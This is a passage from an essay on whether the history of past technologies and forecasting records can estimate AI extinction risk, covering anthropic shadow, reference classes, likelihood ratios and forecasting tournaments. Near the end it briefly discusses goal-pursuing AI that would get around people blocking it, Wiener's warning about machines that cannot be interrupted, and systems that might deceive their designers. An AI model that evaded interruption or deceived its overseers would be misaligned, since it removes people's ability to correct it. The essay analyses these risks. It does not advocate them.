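In one example, the chance of an eruption, P, is 50 percent and the chance that observers survive one, Q, is 10 percent. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have an eruption, and observers survive in 50 of those. Adding the 500 worlds with no eruption gives 550 worlds with observers, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us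 no confidence at all about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in natural hazards, especially asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares. They say it is generally hard to learn about human-made hazards from the deep past, so anyone who applies their result to technology is extending it. They discuss one exception, the particle collider. Physicists had argued that colliders must be safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies than colliders produce for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice.

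### Why survival still counts as evidence

Suppose there are another 3,200 imaginary planets, on which each of the five technologies has only a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. About 3,040 of these survive. Their historians find the same perfect record as the historians on the 100 lucky planets, so none of them can tell for certain which kind of planet they live on. But survival is still evidence of lower risk. About 97 percent of the surviving planets are the safer kind, so historians who know nothing else should be confident that they live on one.

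Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, bases the main philosophical objection on this point. Suppose that a planet has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption, and that we look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. That record would be typical of survivors on a planet with a 50 percent chance of an eruption in each period, which is where the factor of 5.5 comes from. But such a planet gets through eleven periods only about once in 700 attempts, while a planet with a one in eleven chance of an eruption in each period gets through about two times in five. Overall, a history of survival with exactly one eruption is about 70 times as likely at the lower rate. Survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but they are also rarer where eruptions are common. In Thomas's view, these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a sound estimate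 after all.

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist even if volcanic eruptions had wiped out life on Earth. Jill studies Earth's history and estimates the risk of an eruption from how often eruptions have happened, as she would estimate a coin's bias from past flips. Jack knows everything she knows. Only Jill could have discovered a lifeless Earth, but they have the same evidence, so Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions.

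Ordinary survivorship bias is different because it comes from how the researcher finds the survivors. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the diet would deserve a closer look. Thomas claims only that the comparison with centenarians can't settle the matter, not that our own history exactly matches either case.

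*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to test whether survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so it matters which one you use for a second round. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. One reader replied that the survivor's view differs from an outsider's because survivors only see histories in which they lived, but later withdrew the argument.

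The essay's case for an anthropic shadow can be defended only by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and that we should treat ourselves as a random pick from the observers at exactly our stage of history. Picking from a different group of observers gives a different answer. In an earlier book, Bostrom himself wrote that such reasoning is respectable only if its conclusions don't depend much on which group is chosen.

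These objections seem right to me as a matter of probability, or at least the roulette case is very hard to answer.

Thomas grants that the analysis depends on a contested principle about when to match our beliefs to known chances, but giving up that principle would mean revising much of our everyday reasoning about coins and dice.

The dispute also affects how safe colliders look. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) uses the date of Earth's formation to avoid relying on Earth's survival. If disasters often destroyed whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and Earth formed fairly late. By Thomas's account, this method implies that such disasters happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years, at 95 percent confidence. Counting our survival as ordinary evidence gives a limit of once every 4.5 billion years,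 which is more reassuring.

For technology, the larger problem is that survival is weak evidence of safety even before we discount it for survivorship bias. Surviving five technologies is strong evidence against each having carried a 50 percent chance of extinction, but hardly any evidence against a 5 percent chance, since 77 percent of planets would survive five risks of that size. The volcano models also assume a fixed rate, and there is no reason to think that the railway and AI carry the same risk.

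### Evidence that extinction could not have hidden

Ćirković and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that does not depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and craters last far longer on the Moon than on Earth. We can't observe other civilisations or their inventions, but some evidence about technology also does not depend on our survival.

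One source of evidence is catastrophes that kill many people but leave others to record them. Suppose that dangerous planets each develop five technologies, and that each technology has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, a 25 percent chance of killing a large part of the population, and a 25 percent chance of doing neither. On the planets that survive, half of the technologies would have caused a huge disaster, and only about 3 percent of these planets would have had no such disaster. So a history without huge disasters is evidence of safety, even if survival itself doesn't count as evidence. This reasoning assumes that technologies that risk extinction also risk smaller disasters. A bomb that ignited the atmosphere, for instance, would have had no smaller version to serve as a warning.

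Near misses are also useful evidence. Observer selection makes them look rarer than they were only if they could have ended in extinction, because then some of the worlds that had them have no historians. A nuclear war in 1962 would almost certainly have left survivors, so this bias barely affects the Cold War record. That is a reason to take the period's close calls at face value, and to take some comfort from the fact that no war followed.

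Survivorship bias barely affects cases where the harm fell on another group. Europeans could record what happened to the Aztecs, and we can dig up the bones of mammoths, because neither disaster threatened the people who later studied it. These cases are therefore especially useful for testing the agent arguments. But they have their own bias, because conquests leave more records than occasions when a stronger group left a weaker one alone.

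### How the class decides the verdict

Even with a list free of all these biases, someone would have to decide which cases to include. People who compare AI with past cases usually choose a reference class without defending it, and that choice can determine their conclusion.

| Reference class | Some members | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Can openers, railways, vaccines, nuclear weapons | Existential danger is extremely rare |
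| Weapons | Longbows, machine guns, poison gas, bombers, nuclear weapons | No extinction, but great and growing power to kill |
| Feared technologies | Telegraphs, electricity, spliced genes, leaded petrol | Fears of extinction mostly false, fears of lesser harm often right |
| Technologies that experts thought could end humanity | Nuclear weapons, self-copying nanomachines | Few cases, and several still unresolved |

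Most patented technologies are small improvements to things like can openers, and hardly anyone on either side thinks AI resembles those. The United States alone has granted more than 10 million patents. James A. Lewis, writing for CSIS, considers nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe, so counting every patent as a past case makes AI look almost certainly safe.

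Comparing AI with weapons makes AI look far more threatening, but most AI systems, unlike weapons, are not designed to do harm. The comparison is reasonable for a military system that selects targets, but much less so for a program that drafts letters.

Most sceptics have in mind the class of "feared technologies", which is the hardest to define because somebody has feared nearly everything. It also leaves out dangers that nobody noticed, such as chlorofluorocarbons before 1974. Its record measures how often the people who gave warnings were right, rather than how reliable any particular argument is. That record is also hard to score. Brookings observes that most inventions had both good and bad results, and a reader of Transformer, a publication about AI, contrasts Plato, who was wrong about writing, with the critics of social media algorithms, who were largely right.

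The past technologies most like AI for this purpose are those that experts thought could end humanity, and there are very few. The alarm about igniting the air was false, the one about nuclear war is unresolved, and the one about self-copying nanomachines is untested. A more recent case is mirror life, bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged others not to make them. Nobody has, so that alarm is untested too. Bombers count only if we include technologies that experts thought could end civilisation, and Lord Kelvin's fear about oxygen counts only if one eminent expert is enough. Adding both would make the group look much more like a list of false alarms.

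A wide class of past technologies favours sceptics of an AI risk argument, and a narrow one favours its defenders. The two sides disagree about how special AI is, and no list of past cases can settle that, because anyone who thinks AI is special will reject the list. A tester can at least define the class by features that people could have seen at the time, and report the results for several classes together. A narrow class also makes it harder to measure how well an argument distinguishes dangerous technologies from safe ones. The tester needs examples of both, and a class of five or six, with half the outcomes unknown, may not have enough of either.

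## Scoring the results with probabilities

After running an argument on a fair list of past technologies, we can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much its alarm about AI should worry us. This ratio is the argument's alarm rate among dangerous technologies divided by its alarm rate among safe ones.

If 40 of 1,000 powerful technologies are dangerous, a randomly chosen one has a 4 percent chance of being dangerous before we consider any argument. Suppose one argument implies that all 40 are dangerous, but also wrongly implies that 768 of the 960 safe ones are (80 percent). Only 40 of the 808 technologies it applies to are dangerous, so learning that it applies to a technology raises our estimate from 4 percent to about 5 percent. A second argument also applies to all 40 dangerous technologies, but to only 96 of the safe ones (10 percent). Learning that this argument applies raises our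 estimate to about 29 percent.

A quicker way to get the same results is to write the starting risk as odds, 4 to 96 or 1 to 24, and multiply by the likelihood ratio. The table assumes that each argument catches every dangerous technology, so the first argument has a ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, and the odds become 1.25 to 24. The second has a ratio of 10, so the odds become 10 to 24.

| Alarms among safe technologies | Likelihood ratio | Risk after an alarm, starting from 4 percent |
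|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 4 percent |
| 8 in 10 | 1.25 | 5 percent |
| 5 in 10 | 2 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 81 percent |

Even at a ratio of 10, most alarms are false, as they were for the smoke detector that was still worth heeding.

When several arguments agree, we can multiply their likelihood ratios only if their errors are independent. One argument with a ratio of 10 would raise a 4 percent risk to 29 percent, and a second, independent argument with the same ratio would raise it to 81 percent. If the second argument only restates the first, the risk stays at 29 percent. The arguments about AI overlap, so multiplying their ratios would greatly exaggerate the risk.

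### The catch rate nobody has measured

No technology has ever caused human extinction, so nobody knows what share of dangerous technologies an argument would catch. Suppose the second argument still raises an alarm about 1 in 10 safe technologies but catches only half of the dangerous ones. Its ratio falls to 5, and its alarm raises the estimated risk to 17 percent. If it catches only 1 in 10 dangerous technologies, its ratio is 1 and its alarm doesn't change the estimated risk.

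The false-alarm rate limits how high the ratio can be. An argument that raises an alarm about 8 in 10 safe technologies can't have a ratio above 1.25, even if it also raises one about every dangerous technology. A sceptic can therefore show that an argument is weak using only safe technologies, but a defender needs dangerous ones too to show that it is strong. Nuclear weapons or the conquest of Mexico could stand in for the missing cases of extinction, but then the ratio measures how well the argument picks out mass death or conquest, and we would have to assume that it does equally well on extinction.

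Testing an argument on only a few technologies also leaves its false-alarm rate uncertain. Suppose an argument raises no alarm about any of 10 safe technologies. If its true false-alarm rate were 26 percent, this would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. By the usual 95 percent standard, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above 26 percent. Even with a perfect catch rate, the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate might then be as low as 4, which would raise a 4 percent risk to about 14 percent. Ruling out false-alarm rates above 1 percent would take about 300 safe technologies with no false alarms.

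By the same arithmetic, a bad result on a short list is only weak evidence against an argument. The argument from large impacts raised false alarms about both steam and electricity, and computers can't be scored yet. An argument with a false-alarm rate of only 22 percent would get both wrong one time in 20. These limits also assume that the technologies were drawn at random, but steam and electricity were not.

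The wording of the argument from large impacts is the better evidence against it. Any technology big enough to reorganize society meets both premises, so we can tell in advance that the argument will produce an alarm for every future technology of that size. For the general arguments, we can learn more about the false-alarm rate by reading the premises closely than by testing a handful of cases.

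### Confident arguments are easier to refute

The test so far records only whether an argument raises an alarm, but arguments also differ in how much danger they imply. Suppose an argument implies a 95 percent chance of extinction from each of five past technologies. If it were right, the probability of humanity surviving all five would have been 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. Anyone who treats survival as ordinary evidence, despite the dispute over observer selection, should reject the argument.

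If an argument implies that each of the five technologies had a 10 percent chance of destroying us, it also implies that we had a 59 percent chance of surviving all five, so our survival is only weak evidence against the argument.

This helps defenders who say that the general arguments only "raise the chance" of disaster, but the same premises can't support near-certainty about AI. If being large and fast gives a technology a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, those traits give AI a 10 percent chance too. Reaching 95 percent requires a premise that applies to AI but didn't apply to the railway.

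The number of technologies matters as much as the strength of the claim. If a theory gives each of 7 technologies a 10 percent chance of wiping us out, the chance that we would still be here is 48 percent. With 81 technologies, it is about 1 in 5,000. The best-known attempt to estimate the danger from past inventions rests on counts that range from roughly 7 to 81.

### An estimate from threatening inventions

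In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the source of the species figures discussed earlier, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and a list of his own. He picked out the inventions that he could construct a story about risking something like extinction. None had caused it. He then asked what this record implies about the next threatening invention.

Dividing zero extinctions by the number of inventions would give a risk of exactly zero, which is absurd after so few cases. So he started from a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible risk was before looking at the record. He used a standard one for people who know very little, which statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5). Its two numbers work like imaginary past results, in this case half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next invention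 is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

With no inventions at all, the formula gives 50 percent. With nine it gives 5 percent.

Freitas-Groff counted threatening past technologies in three ways. Counting every invention separately gave a 0.61 percent chance of extinction within 50 years, which implies about 81 inventions. Grouping them into distinct categories gave 5 percent, which implies nine. For the third count, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call an extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have looked equally threatening. This gave 6.33 percent, which implies about seven technologies. He also calculated the chance of extinction within ten years. Those results imply slightly larger counts, such as 91 separate inventions instead of 81, presumably because some inventions are between ten and 50 years old.

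All three estimates use the same history, in which the catastrophe in question never happened. The highest is ten times the lowest because they count inventions differently, for example by treating a family of related weapons as one invention or as many.

The prior matters even more, because a record without extinctions adds nothing to the top of the fraction, so the 0.5 there comes entirely from the prior. The next table shows the results of the same formula with two other priors. Beta(1, 1) treats every possible level of risk as equally likely before seeing the record. Beta(0.01, 0.99) suits someone who expected about one threatening invention in 100 to cause extinction.

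| Prior | Risk before looking | After 7 inventions | After 9 | After 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50 percent | 11 percent | 9 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50 percent | 6.3 percent | 5 percent | 0.61 percent |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.012 percent |

The highest figure is about 900 times the lowest, and nobody has disagreed about a single historical fact.

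Freitas-Groff writes that the extinction estimates "depend heavily on the prior", and he suggests treating them as an upper bound. They start from even odds and ignore other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. He also calculated a limit that needs no prior, which is the highest risk per invention that would still leave a 1 percent chance of the record we have. With 81 inventions the limit is 5.5 percent, but with seven it is 49 percent, so the shorter list barely rules out a 50 percent risk from each threatening invention.

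A tester could use these estimates as the starting risk for the likelihood ratio. An argument with a ratio of 10 would raise a starting risk of 0.61 percent to about 6 percent, and one of 6.33 percent to about 40 percent. But every invention on the list is there because someone could tell a story in which it ends humanity. AI is in this class for the same reason, so the existence of such a story can't also count as a reason to think AI more dangerous than the others. Only an argument that would have distinguished AI from the rest of the list can raise the estimate.

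He recommends much the same procedure, starting from a reference class and then adjusting by the odds that further arguments imply. The threatening inventions are one of several classes he tried, which together gave chances of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He acknowledges the complaint that this turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class it likes, but he thinks the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence of using the exercise to find out why people disagree, but it gives less support to any particular figure the exercise produces.

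### The objection that AI has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by 20 percent. They argue that there is no suitable comparison group for extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

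They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. They also consider whether theory could replace precedent, as it partly does for asteroids. No asteroid has ended humanity either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to rarer, larger ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them calculate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable way to use the failures of today's AI systems to estimate the chance of extinction.

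Freitas-Groff's highest figure is more than 1,000 times his lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But the objection applies equally to sceptics who appeal to history, because "Most fears about technology were false, so this one probably is too" is also an estimate from a reference class. If past technologies are too unlike AI to show that the risk is 5 percent, they can't show that it is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor can still use electricity to argue that AI will spread slowly, because they accept that the past offers qualitative lessons, but they can't derive a low probability of extinction from that lesson.

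They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify restricting AI development. They add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

A forecaster who replied at length similarly argued that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Governments also have to prepare for events without close precedents, such as nuclear escalation. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, some writers published articles confidently predicting that it would not. On the prediction site Metaculus, the combined forecast of the chance of an invasion rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January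 and 70 percent by February 11.

The reply also contains an example that unintentionally shows why numbers are useful. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The reply supposes that if the attack happened, this person might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had instead gone from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", the contradiction would have been easy to miss.

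Stating a probability helps show what somebody believes, but it doesn't make the belief accurate. The Ukraine forecasts are weak evidence of accuracy, because the forecasters could draw on news reports of troop movements and many earlier wars, and the answer came within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving odds on a unique event, but they argue that nobody has good grounds for the odds on this one.

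Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record can make up for the lack of grounds for a forecast. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, so the forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. If both forecast a wide mixture of events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

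The result depends on the mix of events being forecast. The exaggeration affects only the rarest events, so it is hard to detect in a record made up mostly of elections and football matches. If both forecasters instead made 300 forecasts about one-in-a-million events, the second would expect about three to happen, and almost certainly none would. A collection of forecasts about rare disasters could therefore reveal large exaggerations fairly quickly. It would still not show whether someone who is good at forecasting dam failures is also good at forecasting AI.

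### How forecasters who start from the past have done

The best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades measuring people's predictions about world affairs, called the most accurate forecasters "superforecasters". Their habit of starting with base rates makes them a natural group to use in testing how far the past is a guide to AI.

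From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds, mostly without success. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. They thought the superforecasters deserved more trust, if either group did, because trained forecasters had beaten subject experts in earlier research.

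Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
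| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The likelihood ratio can compare forecasters as well as arguments. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters', then multiplying the ratios, gives about 65. That figure overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress because the results are far from independent. Better language models improved all four at once. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio of between 2 and 4. The experts also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than the superforecasters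 did.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

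A rule of that kind can have an excellent record until it fails. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of some large catastrophe, which we can read as 2 percent a year. At that rate the catastrophe takes 50 years to happen on average, and until then people who say 2 percent score worse than those who say almost zero.

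We can measure this with the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. After 49 years without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave it a 2 percent chance each year has a total penalty of 0.99, and one who gave it a 0.01 percent chance has 0.005. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the totals become 4.9 and 9.2, so the first forecaster now has the better score. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the scores would never reverse, because nobody would be left to update them.

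### The misses of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI progress have continued to be wrong since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with several groups' expectations. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

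In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5 percent. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail, though he reports that some experts disagree.

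Todd's forecast was also too low, though he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. A forecaster who respects base rates would normally do this, since unusual spurts tend to fade, but this one continued.

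Base rates did better at predicting AI's economic effects than its capabilities. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far it hasn't. The record therefore doesn't show that history is useless for thinking about AI, even though forecasters misjudged what the systems could do.

Sempere suggested that forecasters might be adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation, as start-ups had adapted to low interest rates. He also warned against treating "superforecasters" as if they all agreed. His own group of successful forecasters was fairly bullish about AI transforming the world, while the forecasters the institute recruited for its tournament were less so.

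### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two estimates: the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by some date, and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. The errors above concern only the first, so they don't show that people who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve also underestimate the risk of extinction.

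How much a correction changes a forecast depends on the probabilities the forecaster multiplied to get it. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction from such AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. One thinks there is a 38 percent chance that the AI will arrive and a 1 percent chance that it would then cause extinction. The other puts these chances at 3.8 percent and 10 percent. If both become certain that the AI will arrive, the first person's forecast rises to 1 percent and the second's to 10 percent.

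Faster progress could also change the second estimate by leaving less time to make the systems safe. A forecaster who already allowed for very rapid progress has less reason to revise the estimate than one who was counting on decades of preparation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a sense of how much the speed of AI progress affects risk estimates. It collected four leading AI models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity, a much lower bar than extinction. The median was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. A few months earlier, a panel of human experts had answered a similar question with 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The models' estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI would improve faster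 over the following six months than they had forecast. That change is modest compared with the disagreement among the models, whose estimates for 2050 ran from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

The tournament data support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risks. So far, then, there is no evidence that forecasters who were right about the Olympiad are more likely to be right about extinction. The questions with known answers also covered energy, climate and weapons, so they are only a rough test of judgement about AI.

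## Premises that only AI itself can test

Defenders of the AI risk arguments can answer any historical comparison by saying that AI is different. Steam engines couldn't plan, nuclear weapons have no goals, and corporations consist of people, so we may learn little from their record about machines that could outthink everyone.

A sceptic writing in 2026 argued that the case for existential risk depends on this reply, and that defenders use it in a way nobody can refute. They answer base rates by saying that superintelligence belongs to no reference class, and obstacles by saying that a clever enough system would find a way around them. Since nobody has described the future system in detail, they can give it whatever property makes the next comparison fail. The sceptic thinks this helps explain how people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

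The sceptic also doubts that anyone can predict such a system by reasoning alone. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists disagree about how much the internet added to output. If we can't agree on the causes of past events, predicting an unprecedented one should be even harder.

That is a good reason for modesty, but it also applies to anyone who confidently predicts that an unprecedented system will be safe. Explaining an event can also be harder than predicting one. Nobody can say which cigarette caused a smoker's tumour, but doctors can predict that heavy smokers will have many more tumours than other people. In 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, physicists correctly worked out that one would not ignite the air.

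One reader of the critique replied that a clear mechanism can outweigh precedent. The reader agreed that past technologies are a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. Electricity and television never came close to doing all human mental work, but the reader thought it would be odd to conclude that AI won't either, because it is much clearer how AI could. The reader also saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging whether powerful AI might take control from people, but granted that such reasoning easily goes wrong.

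Earlier cases support this reply only where people could check the mechanism. When Molina and Rowland warned about ozone, no refrigerant had ever damaged the stratosphere, but chemists could measure each step they described. Drexler also described a mechanism for gray goo, but nobody could test the crucial steps, and four decades later the assemblers it required still don't exist.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI could replace human thought because it imitates it, whereas earlier technologies complemented it. The essay adds that if we always reason from continuity with the past, we will never expect a change larger than those we have already seen. Its example of replacement is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they beat the best computers playing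 alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless.

Chess shows that a machine can complement people for a while and then replace them, much as railways increased the demand for horses before lorries ended it. Chess is weaker evidence about work without fixed rules and a clear winner. It also provides no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the computers that beat grandmasters gained no control over anything outside the game.

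### Adding a premise after the fact

The general arguments produced false alarms about steam and electricity. A defender can remove these by adding the condition that the technology must pursue its own goals or be smarter than us, which neither technology meets. But nuclear weapons don't meet it either, so the argument also loses its best example of a dangerous technology. The narrower argument has no false alarms only because it can't be tested on past technologies.

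The whole argument's likelihood ratio is undefined because no dangerous technologies remain to test it on. Conquerors and invasive species pursued goals, but we can't use them to test the whole argument because no past rival was both a human invention and more capable than all of humanity.

With so few past cases, it is also easy to find a feature that separates AI from the rest. Suppose an argument has raised false alarms about three technologies, and a defender looks for a feature that AI has and they lack. Assume the features the defender tries have nothing to do with danger, and each past technology has an even chance of having any one of them. The chance that all three lack a given feature is one in eight, so a defender who tries 20 features has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one that excludes every false alarm. With ten false alarms instead of three, the chance would be only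 2 percent.

For example, AI can write a sonnet, but steam and electricity can't. So the argument that any technology able to write a sonnet will destroy us gives no false alarms when tested on past technologies.

Sceptics can also fit premises to the historical record. For example, the rule that every panic about technology is mistaken, except the fear of nuclear war, matches history because it excludes the case that would contradict it.

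Astronomers made the same kind of addition twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Mercury strayed as well, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Each proposed planet would have reconciled an orbit with Newton's laws, and astronomers could test each proposal by looking for the planet.

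A new premise is legitimate if there is a causal reason for it, if someone stated it before seeing the cases it excludes, and if it makes other testable predictions. The premise that AI pursues its own goals does well on the first two conditions. Unlike a boiler, a system that steers towards an outcome has a reason to get around whatever blocks it, including people. The premise also wasn't invented to exclude past technologies such as coffee. Samuel Butler worried about self-acting machines in 1863, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we can't interrupt a machine, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want.

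The case for requiring that AI be able to overpower all of humanity together is weaker. Defenders proposed this requirement in reply to Grace's comparison with corporations, so it needs some justification besides excluding corporations.

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel criticized several of the arguments and made predictions that can be checked. He expected that if AI developed gradually, people would probably see mild versions of its safety problems before extreme ones. Fairly competent systems would misbehave, perhaps even deceive their designers, without destroying the world.

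In *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), Gyges complains that people who consider doom inevitable have never said what would prove them wrong. One of the two failed expectations Gyges names was that a single program in somebody's basement might rapidly improve itself until it overpowered the world. Training a leading model now takes far more computing power than any basement could hold, and perhaps five companies do it. Anyone whose fear depended on that scenario should be less afraid, though Gyges allows that much more efficient algorithms could make it possible again.

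The other premise was that human values would be too complicated to convey to a machine. Language models now understand ordinary requests well, including much that people leave unsaid. Defenders reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. Bostrom made this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so defenders did not invent it in response to language models. But some of them also expected that teaching human values to a machine would be very hard, and they should count that as a failed prediction. Garfinkel already doubted the premise in 2020, when engineers could train systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters without being able to write down the rules for either.

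### Warnings about earlier AI models

AI has been around long enough to provide some test cases itself. The audit of the "crying wolf" charge, which found no experts who expected trains to end the world, also looked for failed predictions that AI would cause a catastrophe by a particular date. None of the several published accusations it checked cited one, and a public appeal on Twitter didn't produce one either.

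Some demands for regulation found through the appeal look premature. In 2023 a policy organization, The Future Society, proposed strict rules for models whose training took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers would have had to withdraw any model they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already let anyone download a model above the lower limit, and no catastrophe followed.

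The audit classes this as a mistake but not as a failed prediction, because proposing a precaution is not the same as predicting a disaster. Still, the proposal only made sense if disaster was likely enough to justify it, and without a stated probability nobody can say how wrong it was.

The search was not very thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and many of the author's followers shared the author's worries. The result also supports defenders less than it first appears to, because a warning without a date can't be proven wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, which can't be proven wrong until 2043. The audit's author accepted an earlier deadline, writing that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community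 cried wolf.

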